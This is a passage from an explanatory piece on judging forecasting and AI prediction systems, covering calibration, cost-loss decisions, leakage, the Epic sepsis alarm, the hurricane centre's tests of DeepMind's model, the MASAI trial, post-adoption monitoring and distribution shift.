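A reliability diagram shows where a system's probabilities are accurate. An analyst groups past forecasts by their stated probability and plots each group as a point, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical. If the system is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The point for the town's 8 per cent forecasts lies above it, at (8, 12). If the town also draws a vertical and a horizontal line at 10 per cent, points in the upper left section represent forecasts that would lead it to wrongly do nothing, and points in the lower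 right section represent forecasts that would lead it to protect itself needlessly.

Once the town knows about the error, it can correct for it by reading 8 per cent as 12 per cent. Richardson notes that forecasters can generally relabel unreliable probabilities in this way. But they need a lot of data. If 12 floods followed 100 forecasts of 8 per cent, the true frequency could plausibly be from about 7 to 20 per cent, which includes the system's 8 per cent. The town would need about 1,000 such forecasts to be confident that the true frequency was above 10 per cent.

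The Brier score sums up a system's probabilities in one number. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. For forecasts in groups, it splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal. Resolution measures how much the observed frequency varies from group to group, and uncertainty depends only on how common the event is.

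An error can have little effect on an average score but matter a great deal to one user. Correcting the town's 8 per cent forecasts to 12 per cent would improve their Brier score by only 1.5 per cent, from 0.1072 to 0.1056. Yet leaving them uncorrected raises the town's average cost on those occasions by 20 per cent.

Scores that measure only ranking miss errors in the probabilities that leave the order of cases unchanged. The most common is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. If a system's probabilities are always two-thirds of what they should be, it gives 8 per cent instead of 12 and 20 instead of 30, but its ranking score is the same as if every number were correct. A relief agency with enough sandbags for ten towns could safely use this system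 to pick the ten most at risk, but a town that evacuates at a 10 per cent threshold could not rely on it, because it would give 8 per cent when the correct figure was 12.

The two kinds of score can differ widely for the same forecasts. Richardson examined ECMWF's five-day-ahead forecasts of heavy rain that occurred only 2 per cent of the time. On scales where 0 means no skill and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.65 for ranking and 0.06 on the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over always forecasting the long-run frequency. The Brier skill score is lower because it equals the average benefit to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and forecasts of such a rare event help few users with high ratios. Richardson does not blame miscalibration for the gap. Users with ratios near 0.02 got about 60 per cent of the saving that perfect forecasts would have brought.

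Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested whether standard scores identify the better model for a particular decision. They simulated decisions about protecting plants from frost throughout 2021, using ECMWF's conventional ensemble and an AI ensemble called ArchesWeatherGen. The two had similar standard temperature scores. For forecasts 15 days ahead, decisions based on the AI ensemble cost up to 15 per cent less than those based on ECMWF's when only severe cold killed the plants, but up to 11 per cent more when mild cold did. The researchers made up the costs for illustration and checked the two ensembles against different weather records, so these figures are not a sound basis for a farmer's choice of model. But they suggest that the better model may depend on the crop.

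### How many cases a reliability claim needs

Suppose the system has given the town 60 independent all-clears and no flood followed any of them. If the chance of a flood after an all-clear is *r*, the chance of seeing no floods after 60 all-clears is (1 − *r*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 4.9 per cent. The town can therefore be 95 per cent confident that *r* is below about 5 per cent, but not that it is much lower.

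The upper bound on the failure rate after *n* cases without a failure is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a new technique is safe because none of their patients has come to harm. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 cases with no failures, or about 475 with one.

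The larger the possible loss, the more cases the town should ask for. It can safely follow an all-clear only if the chance of a flood afterwards is below *C*/*L*, so it needs roughly 3*L*/*C* all-clears that were not followed by a flood. That is 30 cases for a loss of 20 million and 300 for a loss of 200 million.

The upper bound is a poor estimate of the failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds in later decisions out of caution may make those decisions worse. After 60 clean cases, a user with a threshold of 2 per cent who treated the 5 per cent bound as the real rate would pay for protection after every all-clear. For the same cases, two common methods that use no background knowledge give estimates of 1.6 and 0.8 per cent, so a user with a threshold of 1 per cent would decide differently depending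 on the method. Winkler and his colleagues advise using everything else one knows, which for a flood model might include how often similar models have failed. The town can demand a low upper bound before it adopts a system, but should then act on its best estimate of the failure rate.

These numbers also assume that the cases are independent, and weather cases often aren't. Testers need many floods to measure what share a system misses, but a town that floods once in 20 years would take 6,000 years to have 300. They therefore combine results from many places. Suppose that a model correctly forecasts dangerous heat in 300 neighbouring towns during one heatwave. The same area of high pressure covered all of them, so if the model had put it 500 km too far west, that one error would have made most of the forecasts wrong.

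If *ρ* is the correlation between the results for any two towns, *n* towns provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 towns are worth two cases, and even with 0.1 they are worth only about ten. Successive days of one heatwave overlap in the same way, as do successive forecasts of one storm. A cautious buyer should count heatwaves rather than towns.

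### Losses that the simple rule leaves out

The cost-loss rule minimizes average expense over many decisions, but later savings can't make up for a flood that destroys a town or drowns people. When a loss is irreversible, it makes sense to protect at a lower probability than *C*/*L*, and for a decision made only once there may be no long run to average over. The simple rule also ignores the option of waiting. If a better forecast is due in six hours and the town would still have time to evacuate, waiting may be the best choice.

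The loss may also vary greatly between floods. Suppose that nine floods in ten do 10 million of preventable damage, and the tenth breaks the levee and does 400 million. The average loss is 49 million, so the correct threshold is 2/49, or about 4 per cent. Using the loss from a typical flood would give 2/10, or 20 per cent. Most of the average comes from levee-breaking floods, which the town may never have seen, so the correct threshold is itself uncertain.

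Low thresholds are hard for forecasting systems too. An ensemble of 50 runs can't directly express a probability between 0 and 2 per cent, because each run is 2 per cent of the total. In an idealized study, Richardson found that ensembles of several hundred runs could still bring gains for rare events and users with low cost-loss ratios. AI models make such large ensembles practical, but a thousand runs of one model can all share the same fault. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) compared several models and found that they provided little if any value for rain or wind events at cost-loss ratios below 0.01.

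The rule also adds up costs and losses as if one person bore them all. A dam operator who opens the gates to save a city may flood the farms downstream. An evacuation may only inconvenience a salaried family, while hourly workers can lose the wages they need for rent. Measuring losses in money can also favour the rich. If protecting a street costs the same everywhere, but the houses in a poor street are worth a quarter as much, the poor street's threshold is four times as high and it gets fewer warnings. The county can correct for this by counting people instead of property or by compensating those who bear the cost, but not by improving the forecast.

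### False alarms

A town that acts on a 10 per cent chance of flooding must expect many false alarms. When the forecast probability is between 10 and 20 per cent, at least 80 per cent of warnings will be false alarms, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. People may then stop responding to warnings.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, called the evidence on this incomplete and inconclusive for tornado warnings. The most worrying figures come from Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which covers US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people. The analysis controlled for tornado strength and warning length, but places with more false alarms may differ in other ways.

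Surveys have found conflicting evidence on whether people who perceive more false alarms are less likely to act on warnings. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeast of the country. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and it was unrelated to the rate they perceived. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu in Japan, also found no link between actual and perceived false alarms, but people who perceived more of them were less likely to evacuate.

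Experiments avoid the differences between places, but the decisions are artificial. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment on salting icy roads in which participants followed the advice less often when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were, but the effect was moderate. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), people in the UK decided over ten rounds how much to pay for protection from extreme seasons. Those who had experienced many false alarms paid less after a warning. The probability stated in the forecast had a much larger effect, which is a good reason to publish it with the warning.

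The cost-loss model can include these effects. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate *q*, the chance that people act on a warning. Issuing one then saves *q*(*pL* − *C*) on average, so partial compliance reduces the benefit without changing the threshold. But suppose that each false alarm also does harm worth *D* by weakening later responses. A warning is then worthwhile only if *q*(*pL* − *C*) > (1 − *p*)*D*, which makes the threshold

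(*qC* + *D*) / (*qL* + *D*).

With 80 per cent compliance and *D* at half a million, the town's threshold rises from 10 to about 13 per cent, so it would no longer protect at 12 per cent. Nobody has a good estimate of *D*, so a town that keeps quiet to preserve its credibility accepts a known, immediate risk without knowing how much it will benefit later.

### Better than the available alternative

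Meeting the town's standard doesn't show that a system improves on the advice the town already has, and a system that falls short may still be the best available. Forecasters usually measure a forecast's economic value on a scale based on savings. A score of 1 is the saving from perfect forecasts, and 0 is the result of relying on the event's long-run frequency and either always or never protecting against it, whichever is cheaper. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, advise users to ignore any forecast that scores below 0. But most towns already get some kind of forecast, so few would otherwise rely on long-run frequency alone.

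Suppose that floods come in one threatened week in 20, that a flood causes a loss of 20 million, and that two systems give yes-or-no warnings. The existing model warns before 70 per cent of floods and in 6 per cent of the weeks without one. The AI system warns before 80 per cent of floods and in 10 per cent of the other weeks. The town's average cost per threatened week, in millions, depends on the price of protection:

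| Cost of protecting | No forecast | Existing model | AI system | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.30 |

When protection costs 2 million, the AI system has a value of 0.59 and the existing model has a value of 0.57, so the AI system would be worth only about 14,000 a week more. If protection cost 0.4 million, the AI system would be clearly better. At 6 million, its extra false alarms would make it slightly worse than having no forecast.

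The same kind of reversal occurs with real models. Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts*, compared five-day forecasts from ECMWF's main physics-based model and its AI model. In some southern European cities, the physics-based model predicted more of the dangerous events, so it was the better choice where protection was cheap. The AI model gave fewer false alarms and was better where protection cost more.

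Probabilities ease this trade-off because each user can choose how likely an event must be before they act. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single one-day-ahead forecast was useful only at cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while an ensemble was useful down to 0.01. A town with a ratio of 0.02 would have benefited from the ensemble but not from the single forecast.

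Published values of this kind can overstate a system's usefulness. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) acknowledges that the best probability thresholds for each cost-loss ratio were chosen after the results were known, so it reports the most that users could have gained. A town has to choose its threshold in advance, so it should set the threshold at 10 per cent, apply it to both systems' forecasts for the same weeks, and compare what following each would have cost.

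## Testing the system on past and live cases

To compare two forecasting systems, the town needs a record of how each performs in conditions like its own. A vendor's accuracy figure is a poor substitute, because it usually comes from the vendor's own test on cases the vendor chose. An institution can build a better record in stages, risking more at each one:

1. The developer runs the system on past cases that it kept out of training.
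2. Somebody else tests it at another site, on cases the developer has never seen.
3. The system runs live and staff record its output, but nobody acts on it.
4. Staff use it beside their existing methods.
5. It becomes a normal part of the work, and staff keep measuring its errors.

Testing a system on past cases is fast. For example, a trained AI weather model can rerun years of storms to show its developer whether it can handle ones it was not trained on. But archived data are tidier than live data, which may arrive late or with gaps. Testing at other sites can also reveal that a system depends on local habits, such as how often one hospital's nurses take temperatures.

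In what hospitals call a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. The great advantage is that the outcomes aren't known yet, so nobody can adjust the system to fit them. The output also can't affect the outcomes. Otherwise, an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might lead a doctor to treat a patient who then stays well, making a correct alarm look false. But a silent trial can't show whether people decide better with the system than without it, because that requires them to use it. Full use then provides enough cases to reveal rarer faults, though by that time the faults can do harm.

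### When the answers leak into training

A test on past cases doesn't show how well a system will handle new ones if its training data included the same cases or close copies of them. Suppose a developer has 10,000 snapshots of old storms, taken six hours apart, and sets aside a random tenth for testing. Nearly every test snapshot has a neighbour in the training data from six hours earlier or later, so a network can score well by memorising those neighbours. Researchers call this leakage. The developer can prevent it by setting aside whole storms or, better, whole years.

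Some leaks are harder to spot. The midnight entry in ERA5, the weather record that most AI weather models learn from, uses observations from as late as nine hours after midnight. A test forecast that starts from this entry therefore has a little information about the future that a live forecast would not have. Test answers also leak when a developer tries fifty versions of a model on the same test cases and keeps the best, even if none of those cases were in the training data.

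Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They reexamined studies in which complex models had seemed much better than an old statistical method at predicting civil wars. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models were no better.

### A sepsis alarm outside its developer's hands

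Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a sepsis alarm that hundreds of hospitals adopted. In Epic's own tests, the alarm had a ranking score (the area under the ROC curve) of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a score of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level examined in the study, the alarm flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and 88 per cent of the stays it flagged had no sepsis.

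Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the alarm before using it. But in 2022 the news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model. Epic adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, made the alarm depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first.

The antibiotic orders were a form of leakage, because a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in the original model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The ranking score was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and roughly chance for those made before the doctor first ordered a blood culture. An alarm that only repeats a doctor's suspicion can therefore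 score well on old records without being useful on the ward.

### The hurricane centre's trial

The National Hurricane Center moved through the stages much faster with DeepMind's model. WLRN reports that DeepMind released the model in June 2025, and Dan Brown told AFP (in The Straits Times) that the centre began using AI models in operations late that month. Wallace Hogsett, who led the work, explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that the centre and its partners tested the AI tools before using them for any operational decision. Forecasters then brought the tools into the official forecasts as they gained experience during the season.

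The model's first big live test was Hurricane Erin in August 2025, whose winds rose by 75 knots in 24 hours. James Franklin, a former head of the centre's forecasters, said in CBS News' *Google's AI hurricane model impresses in first real-time test with Hurricane Erin* that the model's track forecast was the most accurate for Erin's first three days and that it beat the other guidance on intensity.

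There was little time for a silent trial. Early use was reasonable, because the conventional models were still running and people still wrote every forecast. But it meant forecasters could see DeepMind's output while they wrote the official forecast, so the two were no longer independent. If the official forecast improved in 2025, DeepMind's model may be part of the reason, and comparing the two can understate how much the model added.

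After each season the centre compares its forecasts with the best track, its final record of each storm. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, did this for 2025. They compared models only on occasions when every model had a forecast, so none could gain by missing the hard cases, and they scored the version of each that forecasters had at their deadline. The average errors in the position of Atlantic storms, converted to kilometres, were:

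| Hours ahead | DeepMind | Official forecast | European physics-based model | American physics-based model (GFS) | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 49 | 58 | 70 | 85 | 170 |
| 48 | 77 | 91 | 121 | 146 | 135 |
| 72 | 123 | 151 | 190 | 238 | 103 |
| 96 | 207 | 211 | 234 | 410 | 78 |
| 120 | 321 | 312 | 323 | 671 | 59 |

Three days ahead, DeepMind's error was 18 per cent smaller than the official forecast's and 35 per cent smaller than the European physics-based model's. At five days, the official forecast was slightly better than DeepMind's, and the centre's corrected blend of models, HCCA, was better still, with an error of 301 km.

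The results for intensity were much closer. These are the average errors in maximum wind, in knots:

| Hours ahead | DeepMind | Official forecast | US regional hurricane model (HAFS-A) | European physics-based model | No-skill baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 48 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| 96 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 20.6 | 32.2 | 35.0 |
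| 120 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 35.3 | 37.3 |

A model has skill only if it predicts more accurately than the baseline, a simple statistical forecast based only on the storm's behavior so far and the behavior of past storms.

In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's advantage in forecasting storm tracks was largest at long range. Its five-day track error was 162 km, compared with 207 km for the official forecast. But the official intensity forecast was better than DeepMind's at every lead time there.

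These averages come from few storms. The Atlantic had 13 in 2025, and DeepMind's model wasn't available for the first two, so the 103 three-day forecasts cover at most 11 storms and amount to far fewer than 103 independent cases. The season's results show that DeepMind's model was among the best available, but there were too few storms to rank models with averages as close as 207 km and 211 km.

### Why the accounts of 2025 differ

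Press reports were more enthusiastic about these results than the centre was. Some of the difference is only a matter of units. Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official track forecast up to 72 hours, although an 18 per cent smaller error sounds like more than that. They were comparing skill, which they define as

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

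The track baseline's error at 72 hours was 544 km, so DeepMind's skill was 77 per cent and the official forecast's was 72. The 28 km difference between the two forecasts is about 5 per cent of the baseline's error, but about 19 per cent of the official forecast's error of 151 km.

Other claims were wrong, or became wrong when the final figures arrived. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) says DeepMind beat the official forecast at nearly every lead time for track and at most for intensity. The track claim holds for the Atlantic, where DeepMind led at seven of the eight lead times the centre scores. On intensity, it led at only three (36, 48 and 60 hours), tied at 72 hours and trailed at the other four.

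In *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, Jacobs (2025) gave preliminary five-day track errors of 165 nautical miles for DeepMind and 360 for GFS. The final figures were 173 and 362. Jacobs also wrote that DeepMind had outperformed the official forecast and the consensus models, but DeepMind was less accurate at five days than the official forecast, whose final error was 168.5.

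Hogsett also overstated the centre's case. He said in the National Weather Service interview that the official forecast was the most skilful and consistent, surpassing any individual model. His own centre's figures contradict the claim about skill for Atlantic track forecasts up to four days ahead in 2025. Official forecasts are strong on consistency, meaning that they change little from one issue to the next.

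### DeepMind's own test

DeepMind and its partners published their evaluation in *Nature* in August 2026, more than a year after the centre began using the model. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), they tested it on cyclones from 2023 and 2024 and found that it gave more than a day of extra lead time over other leading models. Its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as those models' two-day forecasts. Infobae reports that the test covered more than 200 cyclones, far more than one Atlantic season can provide.

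The centre's 2025 figures can be used to check this claim because they come from live forecasts. DeepMind's three-day track error was 123 km, close to the European physics-based model's two-day error of 121 km, so the gain over that model was about a day. The gain shrank at longer range, to almost nothing at five days. At three days, the gain over the official forecast was only about nine hours. "An extra day" is therefore a fair summary of the comparison with older models at shorter range, but people in Florida already had the official forecast, so they gained less than a day of accuracy.

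The two evaluations are less independent than they seem. Cangialosi and Martinez, who are listed first on the centre's report, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, as did Hogsett and Franklin, whose figures many press accounts used. Such overlap is natural in a collaboration, and the centre's scoring leaves little room for favouritism because it compares logged forecasts with an observed storm under rules older than the model. But a buyer should still ask who carried out each test. Google DeepMind has also released the code and settings of the two versions it ran around the 2025 season, so anyone who doubts the results can run those versions again.

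### Melissa and Isaias

A single dramatic success often does more for a model's reputation than a table of errors. DeepMind's model had one with Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots, killing 45 people there and doing $8.8 billion of damage. The centre forecast nearly three days ahead that Melissa would arrive as a Category 5 hurricane. KSL says this was the first time the centre had explicitly predicted that strength while a storm was still in Category 1, and attributes most of the centre's confidence in the forecast to DeepMind's projections.

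Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* gives forecasters more of the credit. DeepMind was the best model for Melissa's track, comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast. For intensity, the official forecast had smaller errors than every model, including DeepMind, up to four days ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm, forecasters already expected it to reach 125 knots over western Jamaica. The accounts are compatible, since a model's output can lead forecasters to make a bold prediction that they then improve on, but saying that the AI predicted Melissa leaves out what the forecasters did.

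Even a perfect DeepMind forecast of Melissa would have been weak evidence, because people picked the storm out afterwards for its severity and the forecast's success. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that Hogsett and a DeepMind representative both warned against judging the model by one storm. Franklin found that it had not done equally well on every storm. One storm can also distort a season's average. Melissa alone raised the GFS model's Atlantic track errors by 20 to 30 per cent at four to seven days ahead, according to Local 10.

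A fairer test is to choose the model first and then see how it does on later cases. If twenty equally good models are compared over one season, one will finish first by chance, and it will probably lose its lead the next year. DeepMind's model kept its lead. The centre added it to some of its track and intensity consensus aids in 2026. Franklin's preliminary figures to 6 September, reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), show it beating the official track forecast again, by up to 30 per cent at five days. On intensity it only kept pace with the official forecast, and HCCA beat both.

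Those figures combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, and in 2026 most of the storms were in the Pacific. WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026) counts 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific and 10 in the Atlantic, where Isaias was the only hurricane. DeepMind's advantage in five-day forecasts in 2026 therefore comes mainly from the Pacific, as it did in 2025. It is still unclear whether the model beats the official forecast five days ahead in the Atlantic.

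Isaias fits this record well. HurriLab, the company that checked the forecasts afterwards, used a score that rewards an ensemble for being both close to the real track and confident. Lowry reports that DeepMind's models came first, the European and American AI ensembles next, and the physics-based ensembles a distant third, with track errors more than double the five-year average. Infobae cites DeepMind's claim that its predicted landfall stayed within 60 km of the true one from three days out. The model's average three-day error in the Atlantic the year before was about twice that, so an emergency manager who heard only about Isaias would expect too much of the next forecast.

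DeepMind's smaller average error can also hide large changes from run to run, which matter to a county that has to decide once whether to evacuate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had much lower track errors overall than the official forecast. But its predictions jumped about between runs, and in Franklin's view the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

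### Good at tracks, poor at strength

A model's record on one task does not show how well it will do on another. In 2025 the European Centre's AI model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast across the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. But Local 10 reports that it showed no skill in predicting intensity, because it badly underestimated how strong hurricanes would get.

The cause is mostly its training data. ERA5 divides the world into boxes too large to capture the small ring of extreme wind around a hurricane's eye, so its storms are weaker than real ones. Training to minimize average error then smooths them further. DeepMind avoided this problem by also training on best-track records. The European physics-based model was almost as poor on intensity in 2025, so opacity was not the cause.

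In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction to its AI model's intensity forecasts. When its developers applied the correction to the 2025 season, the intensity error fell by two-thirds, according to Local 10. This is promising, but they tested it on past cases from the same season that had exposed the fault. The correction also doesn't yet apply to the model's ensembles, only to its single forecast. For now, a county could reasonably use the European AI ensemble to judge where a storm will land but ignore its wind speed forecasts.

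### Testing the decision as well as the prediction

A forecast does not change a hurricane's path, so the centre can score every model on the same storm. This is rarely possible in medicine, because the prediction changes the treatment. A hospital generally needs a randomized trial to find out whether an AI system improves care.

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial whose early results Ratti and Zuchowski describe, eventually enrolled about 106,000 women. In its AI group, software scored every mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read each high-scoring mammogram, as in standard screening, but only one read each low-scoring mammogram. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

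Results for the whole group, published in 2025, were better than the early ones had suggested. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard screening. It produced about the same share of false alarms and reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, so finding more isn't necessarily good. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Screening missed many of these, and they tend to be more dangerous.

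*The Lancet* published that result in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without (93 cases). That is 12 per cent fewer, but with so few cases the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and they could. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening is much less work than the standard method and about as safe, but it does not establish that AI-supported screening is safer.

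MASAI tested a combination of one company's software, radiologists and rules for who reads what, in one part of Sweden. A hospital that let the same software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist would be using a system that MASAI did not test. No one has run a comparable trial for hurricanes. The centre's figures show that forecasts improved, but not how many more people evacuated in time as a result.

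### Testing after adoption

Approval of an AI system usually applies to a version that its developer will soon replace. Lowry told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that conventional weather models are updated once a year at best, while AI models can be updated within months or even weeks. In September 2025, midway through the season in which the centre was evaluating its system, DeepMind changed the part that tracks storms, and that October it put a newer model into operation. By the time of Isaias, a third version, WeatherNext 3, was running. The 2025 averages therefore combine results from more than one version and include none from WeatherNext 3.

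New versions are usually better on average, but they can do worse on some cases. An institution should test each new version on a fixed set of past cases, including the ones that matter most to it, and run the old and new versions side by side for a while before switching. It also needs the vendor to agree not to change the system without notice. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI file a plan that lists the changes they intend to make and how they will test each one.

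A system's inputs can also change while its settings stay the same. DeepMind's model starts each forecast from the European Centre's estimate of the current weather, so its inputs change if the European Centre upgrades the system that produces this estimate, or if a satellite fails. After any such change, the institution should rerun past cases as it would for a new version, if it can recreate the new inputs for those cases.

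Between these retests, a running chart of errors can reveal a gradual decline. The chart should compare the AI system with the method that would replace it, because a season of difficult storms makes every model look worse. Let *d* be the AI model's average three-day track error for a storm minus the fallback's error for the same storm. After each storm, the office updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *d*).

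Suppose the office has decided to withdraw the model if the total passes 150 km. Over six storms, *d* is −40, −20, +60, −30, +80 and +70. The total goes 0, 0, 60, 30, 110, 180, so the office withdraws the model after the sixth storm. It takes several moderately bad storms close together to pass the threshold. Resetting the total to zero keeps a model's good years from hiding a later decline.

The office has to choose the limit in advance. After a success like Melissa, staff may excuse each failure, and after a disaster they may drop a model that is still the best they have. To set the limit, the office can replay the rule on past seasons when the model worked well and count how often it would have withdrawn the model needlessly. A lower limit catches real faults sooner but causes more needless withdrawals.

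Rare failures take a long time to show up in error charts. Suppose a fault doubles a model's rate of missed warnings from 5 to 10 in 100 storms, and the county faces ten storms a year. Over three years, the county would expect 1.5 misses from the healthy model and 3 from the faulty one, which is too small a difference to notice. Staff should also watch for signs that appear before the outcomes do, such as unusual inputs, a sudden change in the number of alerts, or a growing gap between the AI system and the fallback. A gap should prompt an investigation rather than automatic withdrawal of the AI system, since the gap during Isaias appeared because the AI models were right.

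The sepsis alarm shows how useful counting alerts can be. When COVID-19 reached the United States in 2020, hospitals filled with patients whose fevers and fast breathing resembled sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that across 24 hospitals the share of patients setting off the alarm each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The University of Michigan could see that something had changed without waiting for a study of outcomes, and it switched the alarm off that April.

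Michigan could do this because its doctors still knew how to look for sepsis themselves. A weather service needs working conventional models for the same reason, but it may be tempted to save money on them. The US weather agency NOAA estimates that the AI version of its global model uses 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of the physics-based one, according to Local 10. But if NOAA shut down the physics-based model, it could not restart that model during a hurricane and would have nothing to compare the AI model with on the chart. As long as an institution's withdrawal rule depends on a fallback, the fallback should keep running on live cases, with staff who use it regularly.

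## Whether the training data covers the case at hand

A system can pass every test on past cases and still fail on a case unlike any of them. Suppose a reservoir above a town can hold the rain from storms of up to 100 mm. A model trained only on such storms will correctly predict that they barely raise the river, but a 150 mm storm would make the reservoir overflow. Two models could make the same predictions for every past storm and completely different ones for this storm, and their scores on the past storms would not show which to trust.

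Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a system's training data and those in which people use it. In the reservoir example, the inputs have changed, since no past storm brought 150 mm. Sometimes familiar inputs lead to a different outcome. If the town raises its levee, 80 mm of rain may no longer flood the same streets, but a model trained on the old floods will still predict flooding there.

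Warming keeps pushing temperatures beyond the range of the training data. In a stable climate, the fortieth year of measurements has a one-in-forty chance of being the hottest so far. Suppose a town's hottest July afternoon varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 4 °C above the average. The chance of breaking the record in a given year is about 2 per cent. It increases to 7 per cent if the average rises by 1 °C, and to 16 per cent if it rises by 2 °C. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that hot records over land already fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate. Warnings matter most on record-breaking days, because people have prepared for less extreme heat.

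### Measuring the distance from the training data

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, give a procedure for checking whether a new case resembles the training data. They designed it for environmental maps, which a model fills in from a limited number of field samples, but it needs only the model's inputs and the importance of each. The analyst takes four steps:

1. Rescale every input by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
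2. Multiply each rescaled input by its importance to the model, which the analyst can measure by shuffling that input and seeing how much the model's errors grow.
3. Find the distance from the new case to the nearest training case.
4. Divide that by the average distance between training cases.

The dissimilarity index measures how far a new case is from the training data. It is 0 if the new case has the same inputs as a training case, and above 1 if the new case is further from its nearest training case than two training cases typically are from each other.

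Suppose a flood model uses the day's rainfall and the wetness of the soil. Across its training storms, rainfall averaged 60 mm with a standard deviation of 20, soil wetness averaged 30 per cent with a standard deviation of 5, and rainfall is twice as important as soil wetness. A new storm brings 130 mm onto soil at 35 per cent, which is the point (7, 1) after rescaling and weighting. The nearest training storm, with 100 mm and 40 per cent, is at (4, 2), a distance of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. If training storms are 2.7 apart on average, the new storm's index is 3.2/2.7, or about 1.2. A storm with 105 mm on soil at 38 per cent would have an index of about 0.24.

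The threshold comes from the model's cross-validation, in which a developer splits the training cases into, say, ten groups and predicts each group with a model that learned from the other nine. For every training case, the analyst calculates an index of its distance to the nearest case outside its group. These indices show how unfamiliar the cases were when the developer measured the model's error. Meyer and Pebesma's first version set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the indices. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) describes the later version, which uses a standard limit for outliers, the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the gap between the quartiles. If the lower and upper quartiles are 0.10 and 0.26, the threshold is 0.26 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.50. The storm with 105 mm then falls inside the area of applicability, where the cross-validation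 error should hold on average, and the storm with 130 mm falls outside.

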